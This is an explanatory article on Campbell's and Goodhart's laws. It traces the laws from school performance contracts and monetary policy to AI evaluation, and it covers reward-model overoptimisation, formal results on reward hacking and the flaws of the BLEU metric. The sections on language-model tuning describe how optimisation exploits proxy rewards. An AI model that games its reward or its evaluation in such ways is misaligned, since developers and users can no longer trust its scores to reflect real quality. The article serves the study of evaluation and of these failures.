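# Campbell's law and proxy targets in the evaluation of AI systems

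## What Campbell's law and Goodhart's law say

Campbell's law and Goodhart's law both hold that a number tends to stop being a good measure once people use it to make decisions or to control something. In the mid-1970s, the American social psychologist Donald T. Campbell drew his version from the evaluation of social programmes, and the British economist Charles Goodhart drew his from monetary policy. The laws matter for artificial intelligence because developers train systems to raise their scores, and buyers use those scores to compare systems.

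Suppose a town council wants its libraries to get residents reading. Reading is the *underlying quality*, the thing the council cares about, but nobody can observe it directly at a reasonable cost. So the council counts loans, which are a *proxy measure*, a quantity that is easier to observe and stands in for the underlying quality. The count is imperfect from the start, since it includes books that come back unopened and leaves out everything people read in the library. Still, a branch that lends more books probably serves more readers, and the council can learn something from the count as long as nobody's budget depends on it.

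Then the council divides its money between branches according to loans. The proxy has become a *target*, a measure on which payment depends or, in other settings, training, selection or publication. Branch managers look for ways to lend more, and the *optimisation pressure* is how hard they look. One manager cuts the loan period from four weeks to one, so a slow reader has to borrow a long novel four times. Loans rise, but people read no more than before. Another manager clears out the reference shelves to make room for films, which are borrowed and returned every two days. Cutting the loan period corrupts the indicator. Clearing the shelves also distorts the process that the council meant to monitor, because the library is now a worse place to read.

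### Campbell's two claims

Campbell himself distinguished between a corrupted indicator and a distorted process. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) is about evaluation research, then a young field in which social scientists tried to find out whether government programmes worked. Campbell refers to the law in the plural, as "pessimistic laws", because it makes two claims. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Both claims are about degree, so the law does not imply that a measure becomes worthless as soon as someone attaches a reward to it.

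Campbell offered the law "at least for the U.S. scene" and described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", though he took it seriously. The first qualification is easily lost in quotation. The abstract of *Campbell’s Law and the Ethics of Immensurability* (Sidorkin, 2016) omits it when quoting the law, although Sidorkin goes on to ask under what conditions the law holds. A few pages after stating the law, Campbell himself took Soviet industry as a sign that the problem might be universal. Factories with output targets set by weight made only their heaviest items, such as the largest nails, and factories with targets set by number made the smallest.

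Campbell's opening example compares election results and census figures in Chicago. Elections there had elaborate safeguards against fraud, while the census had few, and those were easy to evade. Yet people in the region distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. He argued that people had always had a reason to tamper with votes, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census to make political decisions. This is weak evidence, because Campbell compares reputations rather than measured errors, and elections differ from censuses in many other ways. He also mentions that the census undercounted young Black men, but Campbell's law isn't needed to explain that error, since it existed before anyone had much motive to distort the figures.

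Campbell's police example, which relies on a 1966 study of policing by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, shows the mechanism in more detail. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that they solve. Officers could leave a citizen's complaint off the books, or delay recording it until they had solved the case, and this was hard to detect because nobody else kept a record of complaints. They could also use plea bargaining, in which the prosecutor and the prisoner agree on a charge and a punishment in return for a guilty plea. A burglar facing certain conviction could offer to confess to old unsolved burglaries as well. Each confession cleared a case, and the police rewarded it with leniency, so the burglar who admitted to the most crimes could end up with the lightest sentence. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were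 false. The pressure therefore distorted criminal justice as well as the clearance rate, because a false confession also closes the file on a burglary that someone else committed.

### The Texarkana contractors and their defence

Campbell found a "very clear-cut illustration" in Texarkana, a city on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where outside companies gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, under a performance contract. In *Performance Contracting in Education*, Hall and Stucker (1971) define this as an agreement to educate a selected group of students in which their measured achievement determines the payment, and they count nearly 100 school districts that had used such contracts. A contract might pay a company $100 for each pupil who made a year's progress in reading within one semester, according to a hostile column of the time, the Shanker Institute's *Performance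 Contracting* (1971).

Contractors in Texarkana were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose, and they turned out to be teaching pupils the answers to particular questions on the final test. Campbell also reports rumours of subtler methods in similar programmes. A contractor could give the first test in a way that kept scores low, which left more room for a gain, or teach only the pupils who had scored lowest. Some of those pupils would have had a bad day and would tend to score nearer their usual level on a second test, even without any teaching. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and the contractor would have been paid for it as if it were progress.

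The contractors argued in their defence that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and that they had delivered it. If they were right, the case is not an example of Campbell's law, because the score was itself the underlying quality, rather than a proxy that could be corrupted.

The argument has some merit as a point about blame. School officials chose to pay according to test scores, and a buyer who writes a bad contract shares responsibility for the results. But it was not obvious in 1971 what terms would have made a better contract. Hall and Stucker listed the use of test scores to define educational objectives among the major issues that would determine the future of such contracts.

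But the district wanted education, not scores for their own sake. Hall and Stucker's definition separates the education being bought from the method of setting its price. A reading test contains only a small sample of the questions a child might meet, and the score is useful because it indicates how the child would do on the rest. It stops indicating that when the child has been taught the answers to the sample. If the score had been the goal, the ideal service would have been to read the answer key aloud, and it is hard to imagine a school board knowingly paying for that.

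Milder forms of the practice are easier to defend. Campbell reports that people generally thought it scandalous to teach actual test items, but were still debating whether contractors might drill pupils on similar items from other tests. Such drilling can teach a child something, but it can also raise scores by more than it improves reading, and you can't tell from the score alone how much of the gain is real. Campbell thought that achievement tests may be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value and also distort teaching when the score becomes the aim. On that view, the Texarkana test was a reasonable measure until the contract made the score the aim.

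These scores could no longer show whether performance contractors taught better than ordinary schools. The federal Office of Economic Opportunity ran its own experiment. The GAO, the US government's audit office, quoted the official finding that the firms had not done significantly better than traditional school systems, but judged that the experiment had too many shortcomings in design and execution to settle the question.

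### Campbell's remedies and Ridgway's doubt

Campbell thought that evaluators had to solve this problem to make progress, and he expected it to grow as quantitative evaluation spread. In his brief proposals, he noted that an outside evaluator had uncovered the coaching in Texarkana, and that the Seattle teachers' union had acted as watchdog in a later contracting study. He wanted researchers to study how such discoveries come about and to build the same features into institutions. An outside evaluator is useful because it has no stake in the result, whereas a teachers' union may well have a stake in the contractor's failure, which would make it both watchful and biased.

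He also wanted researchers to study indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion, and named the census and the cost-of-living index. By his account of Chicago, the census may have stayed undistorted because so little depended on it. But he lists the cost-of-living index among the indicators already recognised as tools for social decisions, so if it did resist distortion, it did so while being used that way. He does not explain how, but his paper contains at least one apparent exception to the law, which he treats as something to learn from.

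The remaining remedy was to use several admittedly imperfect indicators at once. Campbell noted that many commentators, himself included, assumed this would help, but that V. F. Ridgway doubted it. As Martin, a professor emeritus at the University of South Florida, summarises it, Ridgway's 1956 article on the harm that performance measures do inside organisations found undesirable consequences with single measures, multiple measures and composites alike. Multiple measures, by his account, leave the person under evaluation to judge whether more effort on one is worth the loss on another. A librarian with targets for loans, visits and children's events, for example, has to guess how many loans an event is worth. A composite removes the guess because somebody has to set explicit weights, but it also turns the measures back into one number, which a manager can raise by working on whichever component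 is easiest to increase. Ridgway's objection is strongest when every indicator is a target. An unrewarded indicator can still serve as a check on a rewarded one. If loans double while the number of visitors stays flat, the council has a reason to ask about loan periods.

### Goodhart's remark and Strathern's sentence

Goodhart's law came from a failure in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, which they used as a manageable proxy for their final goal of controlling inflation. The money supply can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure that had tracked national income most steadily until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a short first-person account, Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have damaged the relationships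 somewhat anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measure each country had chosen as its target.

Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes Britain's experience after its 1971 change of monetary policy as "troublesome and at times unhappy". The Bank of England, where Goodhart was then an economist, had found a fairly stable relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank credit. Once the controls were lifted, banks competed for deposits by offering higher interest. Broad money, which includes these deposits, then grew far faster than the old relationship implied, while a narrower measure of money behaved much as before.

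The banks went about their ordinary business under new rules, and the figure no longer meant what it had before, though nobody cheated as the Texarkana contractors did. Part of the general pattern may occur even without a change in behaviour. If officials pick the measure with the best record out of several, some of that record will have been luck, and the measure will look worse afterwards.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated as a law that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says in *Goodhart's law* that he based it on only limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a worked-out argument in economics that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy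 may not hold under the new one. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that critique and goes slightly further because it also covers the authorities, who like to show that they have met their targets and may ignore manipulation of the results when they see it.

The version people usually quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the audit of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces the sentence to a remark about examination performance. Strathern's version is easier to remember than the originals, but it is also stronger and narrower. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend" to collapse and Campbell described a matter of degree, whereas Strathern wrote that a measure stops being good once it becomes a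 target. Her version also omits Campbell's second claim, about damage to the process. A reader who knows only this version will expect every target to fail and will look for the failure only in the number.

Campbell probably came first, as Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018, although Goodhart's name is better known. An informal research note, *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*, reports Rodamar's conclusion and dates Campbell's formulation to conference presentations in May and October 1974, with forerunners from around 1969, and Goodhart's papers to July 1975. The opening note of Campbell's paper confirms that he wrote a version for a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, also says that the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell before Goodhart.

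### Who applies the pressure in AI evaluation

In Campbell's and Goodhart's cases, people responded to pressure from institutions. AI evaluation adds a source of pressure that neither of them considered, a training algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model, over many small steps, in whatever direction raises a score called the *reward*. The algorithm has no intentions and no information about what the score is for. A police officer who considers leaving a complaint off the books may hesitate out of conscience or fear of discovery, but nothing similar restrains the algorithm. If a change in the model raises the reward without improving the underlying quality, only the design of the training can keep that change out.

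*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term overoptimisation for the point at which a metric that could once improve a system has been used so heavily that optimising it further is useless or harmful. The paper distinguishes several ways this can happen.

Developers also put pressure on a score, even when they never train on it. A developer who tests twenty versions of a system and releases the one with the highest score is selecting for a high score, just as a central bank selects for a good measure when it picks the best-behaved definition of money. The pressure increases with each version tested.

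Institutions add pressure at the last stage, much as they did in Texarkana. If a hospital chooses diagnostic software by its published accuracy, or a funder pays by results, the seller has a reason to raise the figure in any way the contract doesn't forbid. The same score can come under pressure at all these stages if a developer trains on it, uses it to choose which version to release, and then advertises it to buyers, all before anyone has checked the underlying quality.

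## How optimising a measure pulls it away from the underlying quality

Optimising a measure can make it diverge from the underlying quality in at least four ways, which Manheim and Garrabrant label regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Some of these failures only make the top-scoring system look better than it is, while others leave the evaluator worse off than before.

### Four routes

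In the *regressional* route, the proxy measure is the underlying quality plus some error, so selecting the highest score favours both high quality and lucky error. The winner of a one-off spelling test is probably a good speller who also happened to know that day's words, so their next score will tend to regress towards the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant think that every inexact measure is subject to this effect.

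On the *extremal* route, selection pushes scores beyond the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. An engineer who learned how readings relate to damage in ordinary weather will then underestimate the damage from a hurricane. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar example for language models. If longer answers were always better in a scoring model's training examples, the model will keep rewarding length well past the point where more words help.

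The *causal* route is open when somebody can raise the proxy without raising the quality. For example, a teacher can raise the class average by altering the marks in the register. Answer length can fail in the same way. Informative answers tend to be long because information takes up space, so an editor who picks the longest of ten finished answers may well get an informative one. If the editor instead tells the writers to double their word count, they will add padding, which weakens the link between length and information that picking from finished answers leaves unchanged.

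In the *adversarial* route, a second party has its own aim and knows how the evaluator will use the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, and the Texarkana contractors fit too, since they wanted to be paid whether or not the children could read. In a University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza describes how the French government in colonial Hanoi paid a reward for every rat tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, presumably because the catchers had let them go to breed, and some people set up rat farms. A training algorithm has no such aim, but it can still reach a loophole by one of the other routes.

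An online post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the scheme's adversarial category is too broad and that selection on noise doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The point about noise is fair. When a buyer picks the candidate with the highest score, every score is as accurate as it was before, and the only mistake is to take the winning score at face value. But selection on noise is present in every case, so it is a useful baseline for judging how much worse the other categories are.

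### The best of 100 candidates

Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a system. Each version's quality G is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer sees only each version's score, the proxy M = G + e, where the error e is drawn independently from the same distribution.

Variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the highest score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Quality and error have the same spread, so on average each accounts for half of a score, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.77.

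A version chosen at random would have an expected quality of 0, and one chosen by a developer who could see G directly would have an expected quality of 2.51. Choosing by the proxy therefore achieves about 70 per cent of the possible improvement, but the score overstates the gain by a factor of two. If the developer tests the winner again with fresh questions, the new score will average 1.77, because the luck that raised the first score does not carry over.

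Gao and colleagues give the general rule that, when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of a score's excess over the average that reflects real quality is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)). An error with half the standard deviation of quality would leave four fifths of the excess real. The rule also implies that expected quality always rises with the score. With 10,000 versions instead of 100, the top score averages about 5.45 and its expected quality about 2.72. Testing a hundred times as many versions gains the developer less than one unit of quality and widens the gap between score and quality by the same amount. The same arithmetic applies to a team that submits many versions to a public leaderboard and reports the best.

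### Why the tails of the error matter

That reassuring result depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A candidate with a score of 10 could have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or an average quality of 0 and an error of 10. Both are very unlikely, but the first is about 70 billion times more likely than the second, so an extreme score is still good evidence of high quality.

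If the error instead follows a power law, with a probability density that falls as the fourth power of the error's size, an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5. A quality of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than average quality. Almost every candidate with a score of 10 therefore has roughly average quality and an error near 10.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider an evaluator who accepts only items that score above some threshold, and ask how the expected quality of the accepted items changes as the threshold rises. They call a distribution heavy-tailed when the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected quality falls back to the average for all items. If the error has a light enough tail and quality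 has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

As selection tightens, quality can improve before it falls back to the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe a case in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, with a spread 1/256 that of quality. Score and quality are almost perfectly correlated across all candidates, but as selection tightens, expected quality first rises and then drops sharply to where it began. Their rough estimate from cases like this is that, with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and quality, keeping fewer than about the top 49 per cent of candidates can be counterproductive, and that safely choosing the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to thick-tailed errors. For normal errors, they find that the correlation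 falls only very slowly, so an evaluator needs to know the shape of the error as well as the correlation to decide how selective to be.

The effect of optimising a measure depends on whether the measure's error is independent of the underlying quality, as well as on the shape of the error's distribution. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes.

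| Outcome | Expected quality as selection tightens | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed quality with light-tailed, independent error |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, though score and quality become uncorrelated among the top scorers | Normal quality and normal error |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed quality with heavy-tailed, independent error |
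| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is likeliest to be huge where quality is lowest |

The best-of-100 calculation is a benign case. Among the very top scorers, a slightly higher score is almost no evidence of higher quality, but the group as a whole is excellent. The labels are not quite settled, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang earlier used "strong" for any case where further selection does harm, including the rise and fall described above.

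Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form in which low quality makes a huge error more likely. In one version, doubling the score threshold cuts expected quality to about a quarter. Oddly, a lighter tail makes this worse, and the same doubling can cut expected quality to an eighth. With a lighter tail, a huge error is plausible only when quality is very close to zero, so a huge score indicates very low quality.

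A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how optimising a proxy could pull it away from the quality it is meant to measure. A recommendation algorithm adjusts what it shows according to a user's feedback, but the user's tastes also drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift and is otherwise identical to the true measure of satisfaction. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the two correlated at 0.8. The setting with the best proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, although another setting had a true score of 56,539. This shows that choosing the option with the highest proxy score can give a very poor result even when the proxy correlates well with the true measure across all options. The model is far too simple to count as evidence about real platforms, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present it as such.

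### Reward models and the rise and fall of quality

Language models gave researchers a way to measure these effects. Developers commonly tune a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a *reward model* to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn a higher reward. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. To see when it fails, researchers would need to collect new human judgements at many points during tuning, which is expensive.

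Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoided the expense of human labelling by using another model instead. They defined the underlying quality as the score given by a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

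They optimised against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, as in the 100-candidate example. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the language model itself. For both methods, they measured how far the optimised system had moved from the original using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new system's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probabilities. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100.

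With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level:

- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the methods. In both formulas, a sets the early gain and b sets the strength of the eventual decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep climb.

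The best-of-n formula was chosen using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, because a flexible curve can fit almost any data already collected.

Selection on noise alone can't explain the decline, since with normally distributed errors the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in the early gain to noise, and most of the later fall to the extremal route, as the answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, which fits that account. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model began with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score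 peaked at nearly the same divergence. Adding a penalty for KL divergence had a similar effect on the gold score to stopping early.

The gold model is also the main weakness of the design. Its choices always matched its score, and that score was treated as the true quality, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

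### What later experiments changed

The curve for reinforcement learning also applies to some newer methods, known as direct alignment algorithms, even though they tune a language model on people's choices without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The formula d(a − b log d) fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so length was not the only cause.

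In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, trained smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and chose among up to 8,192 answers to each question. The highest gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On their theory, squaring the amount of data, say from 500 comparisons to 250,000, raises the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent.

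Their theory treats tuning as a choice among independent normal draws with imperfect information, much like the best-of-100 calculation. It also implies that the safe amount of optimisation, measured in KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of the data behind the proxy. The evidence for the exact formula is a little weaker than the headline fit suggests, because a plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest proxy (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers without training a language model, so they don't show whether real reinforcement learning follows the same rule.

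Many developers rely on a KL penalty to keep the tuned model in the region where the proxy works. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. A tuned model could behave exactly like the original almost all the time but very occasionally produce an answer with an extremely high reward. If that reward is high enough, these rare answers can raise the average by any amount. With a heavy tail, the original model already produces such answers often enough that making them slightly more common adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. Average reward can therefore rise while the penalty stays near zero and quality does not improve.

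They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards for sampled text looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched deliberately for high-reward strings, but found none that would make the trick worthwhile. Using the best string in 1 per cent of answers would have added more than 13 units of divergence and raised average reward by less than 0.03. This is encouraging, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed reward is only indirect evidence about the error in that reward.

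It also leaves the decline that Gao and colleagues saw unexplained, because independent, light-tailed error should not have caused it. Kwa and colleagues think the error was most likely related to quality. In their example, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail, yet nearly all the extreme scores go to middling answers.

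### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when improving a proxy reward is guaranteed not to lower the true reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The two rewards are *hackable* if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

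Their cleaning robot example shows how easily a sensible proxy fails this test. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. If the robot earns one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable, because it can never score more points by cleaning fewer rooms. If it earns a point only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

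The main theorem covers environments with finitely many situations, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The reward depends only on the current situation and action, and a policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Roughly, the set of policies being compared must also include one that stays in the set after any slight change to its action probabilities. Under these conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Any informative proxy that ranks policies imperfectly is therefore hackable.

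A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. If the proxy's weights and the true reward's weights point in different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise the policy's proxy value and lower its true value. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because such changes are possible within that set too.

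The robot's two-room reward is unhackable because the robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms, and no way to mix them. Skalse and colleagues proved that for finite sets of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) made a minor correction to the proof, which also requires that the policies' patterns of behaviour do not all lie on a single line. Knowing that such a proxy exists is little help to a developer, who has to find it without knowing the true reward.

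### How much pressure a proxy can take

A proxy does not necessarily fail at every level of optimisation pressure. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their strict definition calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite order, even if training would never come near either policy. A reward for washing dishes is therefore hackable if some policy that leaves the dishes dirty would solve climate change, but that is no reason to distrust the reward when the task is washing dishes.

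*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding test, under which reward hacking occurs only when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. The choice matters for the two curves of Gao and colleagues, because between each curve's peak and its return to the starting level, the developer has optimised too far but is still better off than with no optimisation.

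Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, read the theory more pessimistically. They argue that no developer can write down exactly what people want, and that training never fully achieves even the objective it is given. Because the shape of the resulting gap is unknown, nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They consider the strong form a plausible default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, and conclude that such systems need a principled limit on optimisation.

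They are right that the breaking point is hard to locate. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak because they had a gold score, and a developer with a reliable gold score would have little need for the proxy. The claim about the default is weaker. The theorems describe what follows from a given kind of error, but not how common that kind is, and the few measurements so far show real gains before any decline. A developer can also stop near the breaking point without knowing it beforehand, provided that some independent check on quality continues during the optimisation.

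In the University of Bonn interview, Braganza also says that pressure pushes a measure away from its goal but does not necessarily make it useless. He says competition between firms is one restraint, because a company whose internal indicators lead it to make unusable products will go out of business.

Under some conditions, a proxy becomes a better guide to quality as selection tightens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when quality and error both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among the remaining candidates approaches 1. If a few candidates are vastly better than the rest, errors of ordinary size can't keep them from scoring near the top, so stricter selection makes it more likely that the remaining candidates are good.

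## BLEU and word-overlap scores in machine translation

People who build translation systems make many small changes and want to know whether each one has improved the translations. Human judges can tell them, but judging is slow and expensive because someone has to read hundreds of sentences after each change. In *Bleu*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed an automatic metric, which scores a system's output without a human judge by comparing it with *reference translations* written by people. Once a test set has references, scoring costs almost nothing. The metric uses the overlap between the system's words and the reference's as a proxy for the underlying quality, an accurate and readable translation.

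### How BLEU works

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) counts *n-grams*, or runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it calculates precision, the share of the candidate translation's n-grams that also occur in a reference. The count is *clipped*, so a repeated n-gram counts only as many times as it occurs in a single reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would have perfect single-word precision against any reference containing "the".

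Precision alone would favour very short translations, since a system could output a few safe words and leave out the rest. BLEU therefore includes a *brevity penalty*, BP. If c is the length of the candidate translations and r the length of the references, then:

- BP = 1 if c is greater than r
- BP = exp(1 − r/c) otherwise

The final score multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

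BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

A BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, though researchers usually multiply it by 100 and report it in BLEU points. The formula uses a geometric mean, so the score is zero if any of the values being averaged is zero.

Suppose the reference is "the patient should not take aspirin". To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses only single words and word pairs, so the mean is the square root of p₁ × p₂. Capital and lowercase letters are treated as the same.

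| | "The patient should take aspirin" | "Aspirin must be avoided by this patient" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 5 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| Word pairs that match | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Brevity penalty | exp(1 − 6/5) ≈ 0.82 | 1 |
| Score | 0.82 × √(1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.71 | 0 |

The translation that could harm the patient scores 0.71, while the correct one scores 0. Leaving out "not" removes two matching word pairs, "should not" and "not take", and adds a small penalty for length. Leaving out a harmless word in the same place would lower the score by about as much.

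With all four n-gram lengths, the dangerous translation would also score 0, because it shares no run of four words with the reference. Single sentences often score 0 for this reason, but Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. BLEU adds up the matches and the n-grams across all sentences before calculating each precision, so one sentence without a four-word match lowers the score only slightly. Many errors in scoring single sentences also average out if the systems being compared are equally prone to them.

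Critics argue that BLEU was a coarse measure from the start and that it became a worse one when researchers made it their target. The aspirin example supports only the first criticism, since nobody in it was trying to raise the score.

### Many sentences with one score

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) shows how many ways a translation can be reordered without lowering its BLEU score. Cutting a candidate translation wherever two neighbouring words don't match a pair in the reference leaves pieces that can be shuffled without losing a match. For example, "Take aspirin the patient should" also scores 0.71. A candidate with k words and b matching pairs has at least (k − b)! orderings that score no lower. In an 18-word sentence from a 2005 evaluation, counting punctuation marks as words, 10 pairs matched, which gives at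 least 8! or 40,320 orderings. Some longer sentences had more than 10⁷³.

The score also doesn't depend on which unmatched words a translation contains. The same sentence contained "when" and "taken", which were in none of its four references, and a system could have written "black" and "helicopters" instead without changing the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues accept that this is a theoretical point about artificial sentences, and add that the number of orderings shrinks as a translation approaches a reference. But the fault is in the measure itself and existed before anyone optimised systems for it.

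The practical evidence from Callison-Burch and colleagues is harder to interpret. NIST, the US standards agency, ran a yearly evaluation that used both BLEU scores and human ratings. In the 2005 Arabic–English round, one entry ranked first with the human judges and sixth by BLEU. Across the seven entries that the researchers plotted, BLEU accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in human ratings of how much of the meaning the translations preserved. When that entry was excluded, the figure rose to 87 per cent.

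English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries were fully automatic and used similar methods, and most came from developers who had tuned them to raise BLEU. The coarseness of the measure could explain the ranking, because human editors paraphrase and BLEU gives little credit for paraphrase. But tuning could also have raised the other entries' scores by more than it improved their translations. The edited entry differed from the others in both editing and tuning, so the ranking cannot separate the two explanations.

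Callison-Burch and colleagues then tested Systran, a rule-based system, against two statistical systems trained on translated text. They trained the weaker of the two on one sixty-fourth of the data so that its BLEU score was only slightly above Systran's. Three judges rated translations of 300 French sentences, and they rated Systran's far higher than its BLEU score would lead one to expect. The statistical systems again had an advantage in wording, because their training text and the test sentences came from the same collection of parliamentary proceedings.

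### Agreement with human judges

Researchers trusted BLEU largely because its scores correlated with human ratings across systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few very bad systems could produce much of that correlation. Almost any metric will rank a terrible system last, and that outlier raises the correlation even if the metric ranks the remaining systems poorly.

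Their data came from the 2019 round of the yearly competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). For English–German, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.97 across 22 systems and 0.81 after they removed two outliers. For English–Kazakh, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58. For Gujarati–English, removing one outlier instead raised it from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had scored that system too high.

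Researchers usually want to know whether a new system is better than the old one, rather than how to rank 22 systems. Most papers reported gains of 1 to 2 BLEU points. Mathur and colleagues found that human judges saw a real improvement only about half the time when the gap was this size. Even among pairs 3 to 5 points apart, about a quarter were of similar quality. When BLEU showed no significant gap between two systems, the judges still preferred one of them in half the cases.

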